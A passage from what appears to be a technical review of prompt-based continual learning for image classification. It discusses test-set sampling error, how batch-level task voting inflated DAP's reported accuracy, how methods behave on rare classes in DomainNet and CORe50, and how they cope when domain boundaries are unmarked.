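Repeated training runs don't remove the sampling uncertainty in accuracy on SAN, because every run is tested on the same 33 images. If a model's true accuracy on SAN is 77%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about seven points there and 1.5 points in the average over domains. The standard deviation of 0.6 points reported for Lamarck covers only the variation between training runs.

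Average incremental accuracy can give SAN even more weight, since its images determine 46% of that score when SAN comes first, compared with 4% when it comes last. When Oh and colleagues reversed the domain order, Hash's average incremental accuracy fell from 92.4% to 86.3%, while its final accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.5%. They warn against comparing average incremental accuracy across the two orders.

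### Choosing prompts for a whole batch

Some tests of prompt methods have used information that a single image would not provide. *PromptFusion* (2023) objected that L2P and DualPrompt assume all images in a batch use the same prompts, although a real batch might mix images from different tasks.

The clearest case is Domain-Adaptive Prompt, or DAP, which Jung, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Instance-level Prompts for Rehearsal-free Continual Learning*, tested on new classes, despite its name. DAP has no prompt pool. A small network turns each image's tokens into prompt vectors $m(x)$, and another layer adjusts them for the predicted task $e$:

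$$p(x) = \gamma_e\, m(x) + \beta_e$$

For their main results, Jung and colleagues tested batches in which every image had the same label. They say this setup follows L2P and DualPrompt, and they report their results for single images in a supplement.

*Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2024) found that DAP's accuracy dropped below L2P's when images were tested one at a time, and called the original comparison unfair. In DAP, the images in a batch vote on the task, and all of them then use the winning $\gamma_e$ and $\beta_e$. If single images point to the right task 40% of the time and to each of nine wrong tasks about 7% of the time, then in a batch of 100 images from one task, the right task gets about 40 votes and each wrong one about 7, so the vote is almost always correct.

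Jung and colleagues' own ablation fits this explanation:

| Version | CIFAR-100 (%) | Satellite images (%) | Skin lesions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualPrompt | 85.9 | 76.5 | 53.8 |
| DAP without the task adjustment | 79.8 | 52.0 | 41.6 |
| DAP | 94.1 | 98.2 | 84.2 |
| Fine-tuning on all tasks at once | 94.2 | 99.0 | 84.7 |

DAP nearly matches joint training, but without the layer that uses the predicted task, it falls below DualPrompt on all three datasets. Jung and colleagues say that DAP tolerates errors in task prediction fairly well, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the survey's result.

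Single images often lead to the wrong prompt. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) found that DualPrompt picked the right task's prompt less than half the time on CIFAR-100, so there are many errors that a vote could correct.

The criticism weakens the domain-incremental results less. S-Prompts and Lamarck choose an expert separately for each image, and perfect knowledge of the domain would add less than three points to experts that use the Mahalanobis rule. Wang and colleagues ran L2P from its official code, so the batch may have helped L2P in their comparison, but L2P still scored 13 points below image-only S-Prompts on CDDB-Hard. Batches that share a label are a more serious problem in any setting, because a model could also use a vote across the batch to choose the class itself.

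### Rare classes

In many real collections, some classes have far fewer images than others. *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning* kept the naturally unequal class sizes of DomainNet for training but built a test set with the same number of images per class. The table groups the classes by how many training images they had in a domain.

| Accuracy on DomainNet | Over 100 images (%) | 20 to 100 images (%) | Under 20 images (%) |
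|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 46.7 | 42.0 | 37.3 |
| CODA-Prompt | 46.6 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| S-Prompts, image only | 61.3 | 47.3 | 31.5 |
| The paper's method, DCE | 65.2 | 58.6 | 50.8 |

S-Prompts beats the two shared-pool methods by almost 15 points on common classes but trails them by about six on rare ones. If the clipart domain has only ten bicycles, a shared prompt can keep learning about bicycles from later photographs. In the paper's experiments, later domains improved L2P's accuracy on rare classes from the first domain. S-Prompts freezes what it learned from clipart, so it can't improve in this way. Isolating the domains therefore hurts accuracy on rare classes, which can't be seen from the overall scores of 57.9% for S-Prompts and 45.2% for L2P.

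DCE trains three experts per domain. The first uses the ordinary classification loss. During training, the second adds $\log p_y$ to the score of each class $y$, where $p_y$ is the class's share of the images, and the third adds $2\log p_y$. For a class with 1% of the images, this subtracts 4.6 from the score in the second expert, so the network has to learn a higher score to compensate. At test time nothing is subtracted, so the higher learned score favours rare classes. Because DCE mixes experts from all domains, newer experts can also help classify images from an old domain.

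The loss alone does not explain DCE's lead. In the paper's experiments, DCE stayed ahead when the other methods were retrained with the second expert's loss, and some of those methods got worse.

Unequal classes reversed an earlier ranking on CORe50. S-Prompts had led L2P by about five points in 2022, but with unequal classes it scored 65.8% on unseen outdoor sessions, while L2P scored 81.7%. S-Prompts has to classify an image from a new session using one old session's expert, which may have been trained on few examples of the object.

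### Unmarked boundaries and other tasks

The benchmarks also mark when a new domain begins. S-Prompts needs this signal to start a new expert. L2P can train without the signal, but only without its penalty on frequently selected prompts.

*Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt* (2025) removed everything in L2P and DualPrompt that depended on task identities and trained them on a single pass through the data. Both methods did much worse than the paper's own. Replacing their linear heads with class averages lowered their accuracy further, and the paper concludes that their prompts are unsuitable for this setting. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion, that prompts on a frozen backbone solve part of the problem in streams with blurred boundaries.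 Both papers study new classes, so they don't show how well prompts work when one domain gradually turns into another.

CORe50 consists of video frames, and a model could legitimately use neighbouring frames to help classify each one, because a camera in a kitchen will usually still be in the kitchen in the next frame. The methods here classify each frame separately, so their scores do not measure this benefit.

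There is some direct evidence for object detection, where SOYO's selector did almost as well as domain labels. Image restoration would be a harder test of routing because the output is a repaired picture rather than one of a fixed set of classes. Misrouting did little harm on Office-Home, but it may do more in restoration, where an expert trained to remove rain has no class label to guess correctly when it receives a hazy photograph.
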